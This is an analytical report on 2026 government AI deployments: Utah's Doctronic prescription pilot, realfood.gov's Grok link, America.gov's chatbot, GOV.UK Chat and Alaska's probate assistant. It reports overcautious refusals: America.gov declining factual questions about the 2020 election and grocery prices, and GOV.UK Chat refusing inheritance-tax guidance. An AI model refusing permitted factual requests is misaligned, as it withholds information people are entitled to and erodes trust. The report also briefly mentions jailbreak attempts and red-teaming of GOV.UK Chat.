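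The office considered requiring either access to a patient's full health record or a free telehealth appointment. It decided against a strict rule because, by one estimate, 22% of Utah adults have no regular primary care provider, and the rule could exclude the people with the most to gain. It recommended that Doctronic offer both options and record why patients decline them.

The memo also proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and others of its type. Patients on blood thinners would have to answer questions about bleeding before each refill and see a doctor after about 90 days. The state's slides confirm that one drug has come off the list and that the pilot now has stricter health-record requirements. Zach Boyd, the office's director, later set up a joint working group with the board. The board did not get the suspension it wanted, but these are substantial changes to a plan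 the state had called rigorously reviewed.

### What the first results show

By August, seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in its first stage, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The state had published results from the first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the bot recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. The reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the rest.

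The bot recommended renewal for about 72 of every 100 requests. The first doctor approved roughly 66 of these and hesitated over 6 or 7. A second doctor approved about 4 of those, leaving around 2 that neither doctor approved. The combined approval rate was 97%. The bot escalated the other 28 requests, and doctors thought about 9 of them had not needed escalation.

The 97% score is slightly inflated because the second doctor reviewed only renewals that the first had questioned, so a second opinion could raise the score but not lower it. Someone would also have to recheck the renewals that the first doctor approved to find out how many a colleague would have stopped. According to the state's slides, reviewers agreed with the bot as often as they agreed with each other, which is more informative if the comparison used the same cases.

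The sample was small. Doctronic's own doctors also did the reviewing, though the independent evaluation should help with that problem. The American College of Physicians raised a more basic objection in a letter to the board's chair, arguing that agreement rates alone don't establish that a tool is safe to work independently. Doctors and software can agree on a renewal and both be wrong, particularly when they rely on the same patient's answers. Somebody would have to track what happened to the patients to find out whether the renewals were right.

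Reviewing a small number of cases can also miss rare harms. Even if reviewers caught every serious error, a bot that made one with 1.2% of patients would have about a 5% chance of getting through 250 patients without any (0.988 to the 250th power is 0.049). A first stage with no serious errors would therefore rule out only error rates above about 1.2%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 1,250 cases without a serious error, the limit would be about 0.24%.

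Sampling would then make individual errors harder to find. If the bot issued 10,000 renewals a month and one in 1,000 was unsafe, ten patients a month would get an unsafe renewal. Doctors who reviewed a random 5–10% would find, on average, at most one of the ten.

After three months, the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents, and Doctronic had rated the disagreements between the bot and its doctors as posing moderate risk at worst. These findings are encouraging about the supervised service, but they can't show how the bot would perform alone, because a doctor approved every renewal.

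Doctronic argues that some risk is justified because people already die when they don't get their medicines. Its *The Status Quo Is the Biggest Risk* puts the number at 125,000 Americans a year. The bot could prevent only some of these deaths. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that about 30% of the problem comes from friction in getting a prescription, which would be 37,500 deaths if the same share applies to deaths. His 30% includes people who can't afford their medicine, and a faster renewal doesn't help them. The state's status page listed convenience and support for several languages as possible benefits, but the office had no robust evidence of benefit yet.

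The evidence Doctronic gave the state before the pilot came from urgent care. In a company study of 500 appointments, the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. Urgent care mostly concerns new, short-lived problems, and the office warns in its memo against treating it as equivalent to renewing medicines for chronic disease.

### State and federal authority

US states license doctors, while the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. Doctronic's executives consider their bot part of the practice of medicine and therefore subject to state regulation. Other specialists told ABC News that the FDA should regulate software that directly affects medical decisions. The executives would not say whether the company had sought the agency's permission. "We try not to get too deep into the weeds on the regulatory side," Oskowitz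 said when asked.

Utah can't decide whether the bot needs federal approval. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) that a state sandbox can waive state requirements but not federal ones. Utah's agreement with Doctronic doesn't change federal law, and it makes the company responsible for any federal permits. If the FDA decided that the bot needed approval, the state's waiver would be no defence. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the agency has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene for now.

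Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks Utah has in effect given a medical licence to a non-human. He doesn't oppose AI prescribing but wants it to meet standards as demanding as doctors' years of training and testing. The state's slides list four possible long-term models, including a similar one in which an AI system would pass an FDA evaluation and then complete a "digital residency" under state supervision.

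### More companies and first prescriptions

Utah's next prescribing pilot was with Legion Health, whose AI renews some psychiatric medicines but not benzodiazepines or antipsychotics. It must refer the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania or pregnancy. The Utah Department of Commerce requires the AI to agree with doctors in more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Doctronic has no such thresholds, and its early results of 91% and 97% would both have missed the 98% threshold, although the two pilots may not count agreement in the same way.

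In October 2026 Utah announced three more health pilots, along with outside evaluators. Nolla Health may issue initial prescriptions for acne creams and other topical treatments, starting at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). August AI will renew routine prescriptions, and Expect Fitness will design pelvic-floor exercise and care plans for women. Neither of those two pilots had started when ASCO AI in Oncology reported on them on 8 October.

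| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI may issue | Renewals for chronic conditions | Renewals of some psychiatric medicines | First prescriptions and refills for acne |
| Doctor approves before issue | First 250 patients | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Doctor reviews after issue | Every decision for the next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Daily, for 500 patients |
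| Later checks | 5–10% of renewals each month | Monthly random sample | Weekly sample |

A first prescription is a bigger step than a renewal, because no doctor has yet examined the patient and judged the medicine suitable. But Nolla's pilot is narrower in other ways, since it accepts only adults, offers no oral medicines and excludes severe acne. The company says its system can only choose from approved treatments, using photographs of the face and structured medical information. That makes its output more like a rule-based chatbot's, because doctors can read every option in advance.

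Nolla also says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in real cases. Its system can prescribe without prior approval after only 100 patients. Even if it made no serious errors with those patients, that would rule out only serious error rates above about 3%. A 3% rate may be acceptable for a skin cream but would be much too high for a blood thinner.

Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, considers most of Doctronic's medicines low-risk. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, she said she was more concerned about "scope creep", in which approval of one limited use quickly leads to much wider ones. Doctronic hopes to add injectable drugs for diabetes and weight loss once it has shown that its system is safe, and has held talks about moving into Arizona and Wyoming. Utah has asked the medical board to help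 assess about 40 proposals for new pilots.

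## Two US federal chatbots of 2026: realfood.gov and America.gov

In 2026 the US federal government offered the whole country two generative chatbots with a much wider scope than Utah's pilot, which covers one state and fewer than 200 medicines. Realfood.gov sent people with questions about food to Grok, a consumer chatbot whose advice conflicted with the government's own dietary guidelines. America.gov, which answers general questions about government, gave answers that contradicted the president on the day he launched it. It then stopped answering some of the same questions, and later answered them again.

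### A question box that led to Grok

Realfood.gov presents the dietary guidelines that the administration released in January 2026. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the secretary of health and human services, promoted the site, and a Super Bowl advertisement starring the boxer Mike Tyson sent viewers to it. In February, Kyle Diamantas, who runs the food programme at the Food and Drug Administration, announced that the site now had an AI tool offering "clear and concise answers at the click of a button", according to STAT News' *We tested the government’s official new AI nutrition tool*.

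The tool was a text box that sent visitors who typed in a question to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, according to 404 Media's *RFK Jr's Nutrition Chatbot Recommends Best Foods to Insert Into Your Rectum*. The title refers to one of the crude joke questions that Grok answered. STAT News and 404 Media both quote the headline over the box as "Use AI to get real answers about real food", which doesn't mention Grok, so visitors who saw that version might not have known whose product they were using until they reached it.

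A department that sends people to a vendor's general-purpose chatbot does not control the retrieval, system prompt or guardrails unless it has a special arrangement with the vendor. It is unclear whether the health department had a contract covering the tool, or what safeguards it asked for.

### How much protein to eat

The new guidelines recommend 1.2 to 1.6 grams of protein a day for each kilogram of body weight. Mullin, a WIRED reporter, followed realfood.gov's suggestion to ask Grok and gave it her age, height and weight. Grok recommended 0.8 grams per kilogram, the long-standing official allowance (Mullin, 2026, *RFK Jr. Says Americans Need More Protein. His Grok-Powered Food Website Disagrees*).

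For someone who weighs 70 kilograms, the guidelines recommend 84 to 112 grams of protein a day, while Grok's answer works out to 56 grams. According to a scientific report linked from realfood.gov, the average American adult eats about one gram per kilogram of body weight, or 70 grams for this person. That is a quarter more than they need by Grok's figure, but 14 to 42 grams less than the guidelines recommend.

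Grok's answer was defensible. The 0.8 figure is the minimum that prevents a deficiency in sedentary people, as many Americans are. When Mullin added that she did strength training four days a week, Grok raised its recommendation to roughly the level in the guidelines. The nutritionists she interviewed agreed that the higher range suits people who exercise regularly. The government's own site carries the slogan "We are ending the war on protein," but even according to the scientific report on that site, protein deficiency is rare.

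Grok's advice on meat also differed from Kennedy's. Kennedy had just told a cattle trade show that "beef is back on the menu", and the guidelines' food pyramid prominently features steak. Grok advised limiting red meat and listed plant proteins, fish, lean poultry and eggs as the healthiest sources, in line with the American Heart Association. It also warned that Kennedy's own diet of meat and fermented foods could lead to constipation, gout and "scurvy-like symptoms".

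Grok may have given better nutrition advice by ignoring the guidelines, but visitors to realfood.gov got two conflicting figures, both apparently endorsed by the government, and no explanation of the difference. Michelle King Rimer, who teaches nutrition at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, told Mullin that such inconsistency makes it hard for people to understand what matters for their health.

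Restricting the bot to official pages might not have solved this, because the older allowance and the newer range both have official backing. The department would have had to decide which figure applied to whom and write that down.

Alyssa Moran, a nutrition researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, saw promise in cheap, tailored advice but told STAT News that the models needed much more testing before the government promoted them. Her concerns included generative AI's tendency to repeat stereotypes about eating and weight. Tessa's dieting advice had already shown that ordinary-sounding nutrition tips can be badly wrong for people with eating disorders, some of whom will visit a national food website.

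For a study in the medical journal BMJ Open, researchers asked five consumer chatbots ten questions in each of five subjects, including nutrition and vaccines, in February 2025. About half of the 250 answers were inaccurate or incomplete, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*. Grok gave the highest share of "highly problematic" answers, according to eWeek's *Grok Had Highest Share of ‘Highly Problematic’ Health Answers*. The researchers modelled some of the questions on common misinformation, which made the test harder, and the models they tested were already a year old when realfood.gov added its question box. The results are weak evidence about the Grok of 2026, but they are a good reason to have tested it.

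### America.gov

President Donald Trump launched America.gov in Washington on 29 September 2026. Visitors see the message "Whatever you need from government, start here" and a box labelled "Ask anything". *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website* (Scribner, 2026) notes the site's claim to turn "29,000 websites into one". New York's business bot drew on about 2,000 web pages, whereas America.gov draws on 29,000 whole websites, many of which have a large number of pages.

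The National Design Studio, a White House office, built the site. Trump created the office in August 2025 to improve the look and usability of federal services, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). Its head is Joe Gebbia, the chief design officer and a co-founder of Airbnb. The General Services Administration (GSA) runs the site, as Stan (2026) reports in *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics*. The GSA handles property, purchasing and technology for other federal agencies.

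Gebbia said that the bot uses two models, Google's Gemini and Musk's Grok, and Google confirmed the use of Gemini. The government has not explained publicly how the bot uses the two together. It might use them for different kinds of questions, or use one to check the other's answers.

Unlike realfood.gov's question box, America.gov has its own retrieval system and rules. The site promises "simple answers only from official government sources" and links to the pages behind each answer. There is at least one deliberate exception. If a user types "play Minecraft", the bot recites a bureaucratic rewrite of the poem that ends the video game, in which the player becomes a "constituent". The joke is harmless, but it means somebody gave the bot material from outside official sources, which visitors can't see in advance.

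### The executive order

At the launch, Trump signed Executive Order 14432, which describes America.gov as "the unified digital front door to the Federal Government". The order requires AI used with the portal to be accurate, reliable and transparent, according to Bureaucracy Times' section-by-section blog post *America.gov Is Anonymous Until It Isn't* (2026). The order's term for AI is "super intelligence". Another order signed the same day tells the executive branch to use that phrase instead of "artificial intelligence" but keeps the existing legal definition, according to *Trump Administration*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

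Most of the America.gov order concerns what comes after the chatbot. It covers online services with more than 100,000 users a year but excludes tax filing, the intelligence agencies and the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense). The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the president, has 90 days, until 28 December 2026, to tell agencies how to connect their services.

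People will sign in to those services through Login.gov, the government's shared identity system. The budget office had already told agencies in August to make it the universal sign-on for public services. In the memorandum that set this policy, *Scaling Use of Login.gov to Deliver a Universal Sign-on for Public Services*, Vought (2026) complains that people need several accounts to deal with the government and that agencies pay to verify the same person repeatedly.

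People can use the chatbot itself without signing in. Gebbia said at the launch that it does not track users, and according to the site's privacy page, it saves no conversations. That helps people who want to ask about bankruptcy or a sexually transmitted disease without leaving a record. But if the operator really keeps no transcripts, errors are harder to find, because it has to rely on invented test questions, user feedback and journalists.

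### The first two days

Reporters and politicians immediately tested the bot on subjects where Trump's claims conflict with official records. *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026) lists several results. Trump had said that Americans pay the lowest prescription-drug prices in the world, and the bot answered that official data do not show this. He had also said that children were required to have 72 vaccine injections. The bot explained that the federal government gives doctors guidance but does not require this, and that combination vaccines reduce the number of injections.

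Trump had also said that "tens of thousands" of farms and ranches went bankrupt under President Joe Biden. The bot cited 139 filings in 2023 under Chapter 12, the part of bankruptcy law meant for family farmers. That figure leaves out Biden's other years in office and filings under other chapters, but the gap is far too large for those omissions to explain.

Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, shared the bot's statement that Biden won the 2020 election and called it "a straight answer from someone in the Trump administration". The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, a research group, found that the answers were generally backed by government records, according to *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP in The Straits Times.

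The refusals began within hours. *Trump's AI bot gives mixed answers on 2020 election, Jan. 6* (Lotz, 2026) describes how the bot responded to Lotz and her colleagues at Axios over the two days. The table combines her account with the others.

| Time | Subject | Response | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 September, morning | Whether grocery prices have fallen sharply since January 2025 | Answered: they have not | Legum |
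| 29 September, launch day | Fraud in the 2020 election | Answered: none on a scale that changed the outcome | The Straits Times |
| 29 September, during Trump's speech | "Political questions" | Refusals begin | Associated Press, cited by Stan |
| 29 September, afternoon | Grocery prices | Refused | Legum |
| 29 September, evening | Similar questions | Answered | Legum |
| 30 September, about 9:15 am | The 2020 result, the attack on the Capitol, Barack Obama's birthplace | Refused for some users, while another got the 2020 result | Lotz |
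| 30 September | Fraud in the 2020 election | Refused | The Straits Times |
| 30 September | Whether inflation under Biden was the worst ever | Answered: no | The Straits Times |
| 30 September, late afternoon | The same three subjects as at 9:15 am | Answered | Lotz |

When Lotz asked who won in 2020, the bot replied that it did not provide "political commentary, including election results". A colleague in Florida asked who won the election, then what federal sources say about who won, and got different responses. But asking about official sources did not reliably avoid a refusal, because the bot also declined a question about what official documents say about the attack on the Capitol.

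These were plain questions, such as "Who won the 2020 election?", not jailbreaks, and the site had invited people to ask anything. Most of the people asking were testers who expected an interesting answer, but ordinary users also ask about some of the same subjects, such as grocery prices and vaccine schedules.

### Why the answers may have changed

The White House told Lotz in a general statement that it would keep updating the site to give people "the most accurate and reliable federal information". It did not say whether anyone had changed the bot's rules on political questions. The GSA did not immediately answer Lotz's request for information about its guardrails.

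David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at the federal personnel agency, told Lotz that the explanation could be innocent. If the bot has an instruction to avoid politics, a factual question about an election may be a borderline case, which the model may answer one time and refuse the next by chance. Gemini and Grok may also differ in which questions they treat as political. The site may also store an answer and reuse it for up to two hours.

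Chance alone does not explain the refusals well. Lotz got refusals on three subjects, and so did an editor in New Jersey who asked her questions. If each reply had independently had a 50% chance of being a refusal, all six would be refusals once in 64 attempts. Stored answers could also produce this pattern. For example, if the model refused a question at 9:00 and the site saved the refusal, anyone who typed the same question before 11:00 might get it too, and the bot might go back to answering afterwards. But the model would still have had to refuse each of the three questions separately before the site could store those refusals.

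A deliberate change would more easily explain why refusals on several subjects began during the launch event, but it fits the later reversals less well. If staff switched the refusals on and off for everyone, they must have done so at least four times in about 30 hours. That is possible during a hectic launch, particularly if engineers were trying several versions of an instruction. If a new version reached some users before others, that would also explain why a colleague in Arkansas got the 2020 result that morning when Lotz did not.

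By Wednesday the bot probably had some instruction about politics, because different users received refusals with similar wording. When asked about its rules, the bot told Lotz that it could not share its internal instructions and did not provide "campaign or party information or political commentary". A model's description of its own instructions can be a hallucination, so the answer is only weak evidence, and it doesn't show when the instruction was added. The instruction could have been there from the start, as an ordinary attempt to keep a service bot out of party politics, and been applied erratically by the model.

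Legum's article says that the administration "censored" the chatbot. The timing makes this a reasonable suspicion, but the public evidence doesn't establish it. If officials were trying to stop the bot contradicting Trump, they didn't fully succeed, because it still rejected his claim about inflation on the day it refused the election question. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, told Lotz that the results could come from probability, or that the guardrails could be bringing the output into line with what the president or his party wants.

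Outsiders could narrow down the cause of the refusals by asking the same questions, worded identically, every few minutes from several places. If refusals started everywhere at once and covered many subjects, the likely cause would be a changed instruction. Scattered refusals would suggest chance, while runs of refusals that lasted up to two hours and affected one question at a time would suggest stored answers. The GSA could settle this much faster by publishing the system prompt with a dated list of changes.

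### A defensible rule, badly applied

A government service has good reasons to avoid political argument. A passport website doesn't need to rate presidents, and civil servants who answer phones generally keep their opinions of presidents to themselves. New York's bot would have done less damage if a rule had made it decline questions about housing law.

The questions about grocery prices and the 2020 result asked for facts rather than opinions, though. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the prices and the National Archives publishes the electoral votes. The bot had also shown that it could find and summarise such records. A refusal here withholds the official information the site exists to provide, and the person asking can't tell whether that information is missing, out of scope or unwelcome.

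Even an accidental refusal is damaging if it follows an embarrassing answer. People who saw the bot stop answering questions about the election may wonder what else it leaves out, even on subjects such as Medicare, where nobody has a motive to interfere. A published rule, adopted before launch and applied to both parties, would have protected the operator from that suspicion.

### Thirty-seven health questions

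On launch day, Kennedy told a conference that patients could turn to AI for a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". Céline Gounder, a physician and CBS News medical correspondent, then asked America.gov 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other health subjects. It got some right and some wrong, she reports in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*.

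Thirty-seven questions about health are not enough to estimate the bot's general error rate, but people act on the answers to questions like these. A parent who asks about vaccines, for example, may have an appointment for their child the next morning.

Gounder also points out that the bot's health answers cite agencies that Kennedy runs, such as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). This weakens the promise of a second opinion. A patient who doubts what Kennedy says about vaccines and asks America.gov may get an answer from pages that Kennedy's appointees can edit.

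They have done so before. Until 20 November 2025, the CDC's website stated that studies had shown no link between vaccines and autism. The revised page says the claim "vaccines do not cause autism" is not evidence-based, because studies "have not ruled out the possibility" that infant vaccines cause autism. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Americans more likely to accept guidance from AMA than CDC* quotes both versions. According to CBS News' *CDC website changes to include false claim about autism and vaccines*, agency officials said political appointees made the change without input from the relevant staff.

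The new wording sets a standard that no research can meet, and by which nobody could call any medicine safe. Researchers can look for a link in many studies of large numbers of children and find none, but they cannot rule out every conceivable effect.

In the Annenberg centre's survey, 52% of Americans were at least somewhat confident in the CDC, and these people have the most reason to believe an answer that cites it. The survey also found that the older statement on autism was closer to most people's views, so many readers may reject the new statement when they see it on the page. They may find it harder to judge in a chatbot's short summary, without the surrounding text.

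### Bad answers, bad sources and missing answers

If a bot misreports an accurate page, as New York's did in its answer about tips, the fault lies in how the bot retrieves text or writes its answer. A careful user can catch this error by opening the link, and the operator can look for it by comparing answers with pages.

Checking an answer against an official page cannot reveal an error in the page itself. If America.gov accurately summarised the CDC's revised page on autism, an evaluator who checked the answer against official sources would mark it correct, and a parent who opened the link would find it confirmed. A better model or a better search would not help, and could make the answer worse if a less faithful model would have relied on its training text instead, which reflects decades of research on vaccines. Finding the error requires comparing the answer with evidence from outside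 the government.

An operator can change which questions a bot answers without making it say anything false. A bot that declines every awkward question can score 100% for accuracy on the rest. Detecting such a change requires a record of the bot's refusals over time and of the rules in force on each date. The refusal to answer the question about grocery prices may be an example, but the cause is unproven.

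| Problem | Example | What the user finds on the linked page | Who can fix it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bot misreports a correct page | New York's answer about tips | Text that does not support the answer | Operator and vendor |
| The page is wrong | The CDC's revised page on autism, if a bot summarises it | Text that agrees with the answer | The agency that owns the page |
| The operator changes what the bot will answer | Possibly America.gov's refusals on grocery prices and the 2020 election | No answer, so probably no link | Whoever controls the bot's instructions |

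Some errors fall between these. During the launch, America.gov described the Pentagon as the headquarters of the Department of Defense, which the administration now calls the Department of War. The bot probably found pages with the older name. With 29,000 websites there will be many such conflicts, most with greater practical importance, such as an income limit that one agency has updated and another has not. The protein figures on realfood.gov conflicted in this way within a single site.

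When a bot relies on politically controlled sources, officials also have an incentive to edit those sources, and the incentive grows as more people get official information through the bot. An administration that dislikes the bot's answers about prices could make it refuse to answer, but reporters noticed refusals within hours. It could instead change the underlying page, and the bot would then repeat the new text and link to the page as its source. There is no evidence that anyone has altered a page in order to change America.gov's answers.

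### From answers to transactions

For now, America.gov only answers questions and provides links. The next version, planned for early 2027, will let people complete forms, applications and renewals, including enrollment in Medicare, the federal health insurance for older and disabled people.

Mistakes will then matter more. Someone who gets a wrong answer today still has to fill in a form on another site, and may notice the error there. If the same system explains the rule and submits the application, the user loses that chance to catch the error. The order applies to services with more than 100,000 users a year. In the smallest of these, a fault affecting one user in 100 would misdirect about 1,000 people a year.

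People will also lose the anonymity that Gebbia advertised when they use the site for transactions. The order makes Login.gov the authentication service for America.gov, and at the launch Mehmet Oz, who runs Medicare, presented a plan for people to verify their identity there and share it with his agency, the Social Security Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs. Under the order, this must not create a centralised federal system of records on Americans. Bureaucracy Times argues that one login could still open records held by many agencies, and that the order does not specify what logs the login will leave.

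If users signed in, an agency would know whom it had misinformed and could send them corrections. Signing in could also connect a person's name to questions about immigration, illness or debt. The operator could reduce that risk by keeping the anonymous question box separate from the signed-in service and storing only what each application requires.

A chatbot can't repair the systems underneath it either, such as a benefit with contradictory rules or an agency that takes months to process a form. Robles (2026) reports in *Ex-government tech leaders pitch new vision for America.gov* that in October a group of former government technology officials proposed going beyond a single portal and changing the systems that determine eligibility and enrol people in federal and state benefits.

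The budget office's guidance could address some of these problems before transactions begin by requiring each agency to test the bot's answers about its own programmes, name someone to correct faulty pages, and keep a public record of changes to the bot's instructions. The order already requires transparency, but during the first two days the public could not find out why the bot had stopped answering.

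## Longer testing before release: GOV.UK Chat and Alaska's probate assistant

The Government Digital Service runs gov.uk, the website where Britain publishes most of its official guidance. It spent more than two years testing a generative chatbot called GOV.UK Chat before opening it to everyone with the gov.uk mobile app in March 2026. In January 2026, after repeated delays and several rounds of test questions, Alaska's state courts released a generative chatbot for people settling a dead relative's estate. Both bots can still be wrong, but their operators corrected many faults while few or no people depended on the answers.

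### From a dozen users to everyone with the app

The British team built a prototype in July 2023 and tested it on colleagues, some of whom tried to make it misbehave. The team then tested it with a dozen users before inviting 1,000. The Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) reports that most people who answered a survey liked the bot. Experts who marked a sample of its answers were less impressed, and the team concluded that the bot was not accurate enough for gov.uk. The team also found a few hallucinations, mostly in reply to vague or inappropriate questions. Some users dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted the gov.uk name.

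New York City opened its business chatbot to the public that autumn, using a model from the same GPT-3.5 family. The British team kept its bot closed to the public and continued testing.

| Stage | Users | Questions | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited pilot, late 2023 | 1,000 invited | Not published | OpenAI GPT-3.5 |
| Web pilot, from November 2024 | 10,136 | 23,838 | OpenAI GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini |
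| App pilot, 2025 | 641 | 2,670 | Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Unpublicised app release, from 26 March 2026 | More than 7,800 by mid-May | More than 15,000 by mid-May | Anthropic Claude |

The web pilot was for people running a business. The team linked to the bot from 30 business pages, according to ITPro's *UK government trials chatbots in bid to bolster small business support*, and admitted people from a waiting list. Specialists from the tax authority helped score the answers during development. The team acknowledged in the Government Digital Service's *We’re running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024) that nobody in the industry had reached 100% accuracy, so it would have to decide how much error to accept.

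The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that, for the web pilot, staff scored 1,084 answers by hand, set 99 people five timed tasks each, and asked 15 others to keep a diary for a week. For the smaller, four-week app pilot, the team reviewed the answers to 1,338 questions that the bot was supposed to handle.

### What the team changed

One early fault was that the 2023 version retrieved whole gov.uk pages, some of which were too long for the model. The team now splits pages into sections and keeps the headings with each one, so a paragraph about a tax deadline still includes the name of the tax. It also ranks current, authoritative kinds of document first. DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, an official record from Britain's technology department, says the team filters the site's more than 700,000 pages down to about 100,000 that the bot can search, mainly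 to keep out personal data.

Some people in the web pilot also got no answer because they phrased questions in ways the bot couldn't answer with confidence. The team therefore let the bot ask users what they meant. If GOV.UK covers only part of a question, the bot can now give a partial answer and point to the nearest guidance.

The team added guardrails to check both users' messages and the bot's answers. A language model first sorts each message into a type, such as a greeting, a request for advice or a question that gov.uk can answer. Another guardrail checks the draft answer for advice, bad language and poor quality before the user sees any of it. Answers took 10.7 seconds on average, and users wanted them faster. The team would like to display the start of an answer while the model writes the rest, but it would first have to redesign some of the guardrails, presumably because they only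 work on a complete draft.

The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) says the team can't write fixes for particular questions because the bot covers far too many, so each change has to work across the whole site. This is a sensible rule for any operator whose bot has just been in the news, since correcting only the reported answers doesn't fix other wrong answers.

### What 90% means

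The team's earliest accuracy score was 76%, and its latest is 90% across all topics. The team doesn't say which version scored 76%. The marking was fairly strict, since assessors called an answer accurate only if it met all the standards for published gov.uk content. Many of the answers that failed dealt with only part of the question. If the 90% comes from the 1,338 reviewed questions, its margin of error is less than two percentage points either way.

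The bot also doesn't answer everything. It answered 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% applies only to questions it answered, then out of 1,000 such questions

- 792 get an accurate answer (1,000 × 0.88 × 0.90)
- 88 get an inaccurate or incomplete one
- 120 get no answer.

So about 79% of people with a suitable question get what they came for. This is lower than 90%, though the 120 who get no answer at least know to look elsewhere.

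User ratings barely changed as accuracy improved. In 2023, nearly 70% of 157 survey respondents found the bot useful and just under 65% were satisfied. In the app pilot, the figures were 73% and 64%. The pilot had only 45 responses, so the true share who found the bot useful could plausibly be between 59% and 84%. The two groups were also different, so the comparison is rough. Users can't lower their ratings for errors they don't notice, and an operator that relied on satisfaction surveys might have released the 2023 version.

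During the web and app pilots, people made 508 attempts to jailbreak the bot, and the Government Digital Service reports that the guardrails stopped every one. If each attempt was a single message, about one message in 50 was a jailbreak attempt. The count would miss any attack that got past the guardrails unnoticed. The AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, also attacked the bot before release. According to DSIT, the tests showed a resilient system but could not guarantee that every future attempt would fail.

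Ordinary questions produced more bad answers than attacks did. Even if only half of the other 26,000 questions were within the bot's scope, 90% accuracy would mean more than 1,000 inaccurate answers.

### What outsiders found after the launch

The team first released the bot in the app without publicity, watched it for seven weeks and then announced it on 14 May 2026. The team reported that the bot performed as well as it had in the pilot (Government Digital Service, *Answers in seconds, 24/7*, 2026). The app had 563,000 registered users by then, who have to opt in to use the bot (Trendall, *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*, 2026).

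The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group, which publishes free tax guidance, tested the bot that month and described the results in *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026). The bot did well when asked whether £5,000 of bank interest means filling in a tax return. It did badly on a question about giving a house to a sister, saying that no capital gains tax would be due. British tax law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value. If the owner bought the house for £150,000 and it is now worth £250,000, they may owe tax on a £100,000 gain, even though no money has changed hands.

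A third answer was right only for some people. The group told the bot about a £33,000 pension and asked whether the winter fuel payment, a heating benefit for older people, had to be repaid. The bot's answer began with "No", but the limit is £35,000 of total income, so a pensioner who also earns £3,000 from a part-time job would have to repay it. The bot then suggested checking the threshold, though the group worried that people would stop reading after the first line.

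A reporter for Which?, the British consumer organisation, asked the bot how to reduce inheritance tax. It refused to answer, even after the reporter reworded the question as it had suggested. The guardrail against giving advice seems to have blocked a subject that people could reasonably expect official guidance to cover. The reporter also asked about tax on rental income, and the bot gave a correct answer that left out the new digital reporting rules for landlords. It explained those rules in detail when the reporter asked about them by name, but a landlord who had never heard of them wouldn't know to ask.

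The tax group thought the bot was less than 90% accurate on its questions, but admitted that its sample was small. This may be consistent with the 90% figure, which is an average over all topics. A bot could do better than that on driving licences and worse on tax. Tax matters a lot because it is among the subjects that people in the app ask about most.

The Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (August 2026) still called the bot experimental. New users see three short screens, one of which says that AI can make mistakes and asks them to check the sources. The team planned to start testing how to offer the bot on the gov.uk website later in the year.

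### Alaska's test questions

Probate is the court process that gives somebody authority to distribute a dead person's property. Many people go through it without a lawyer. The Alaska Court System wanted a chatbot to help them and hired LawDroid, a legal technology company, with a grant from the National Center for State Courts (Thomson Reuters). The bot, called the Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA), answers only from the court's self-help pages on probate.

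The project ran late. According to the notes to *February 17th, 2026, Court Leader’s Advantage Podcast Episode* (2026), a discussion among people who worked on AVA, "Delays piled up, expectations collided with reality". The notes also describe the testing, in which the court's team wrote 91 questions that people might ask, put each one to the bot, recorded the reply and judged how accurate and clear it was. LawDroid then adjusted the bot to bring its answers closer to the approved content, and they repeated the process several times.

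The long version of Court Leader's *AVA Test Questions* (2026) has 89 questions, slightly fewer than the notes mention. The list is good mainly because the questions sound like things people would say. One, from somebody whose mother has now died too, begins "My dad died and we never did went through the probate process", which is a much better test than a tidy sentence about successive estates. Several questions are repeated in slightly different words, such as how to sell "my mom's house" and "my dead mom's house". Small changes of wording had affected New York's bot, and pairs like this would expose that fault.

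Other questions took knowledge of Alaska to write, such as whether an estate can lease out a commercial fishing permit, and who inherits shares in an Alaska Native corporation, one of the companies that grew out of a 1971 land-claims settlement. The list also goes beyond probate. One entry reads "My husband hits me", and in others the user asks the bot to act as their lawyer. A probate bot shouldn't try to answer these, but the team had good reason to test how it would respond, because people in trouble may turn to whatever chatbot is available.

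The list comes without the bot's replies or a pass mark, so an outsider can't calculate an error rate from it. LawDroid improved the bot using the same questions that the team tested it with, so a good score in the last round could overstate how well the bot would answer new ones. The team could have guarded against this by keeping back 20 or 30 questions until the end.

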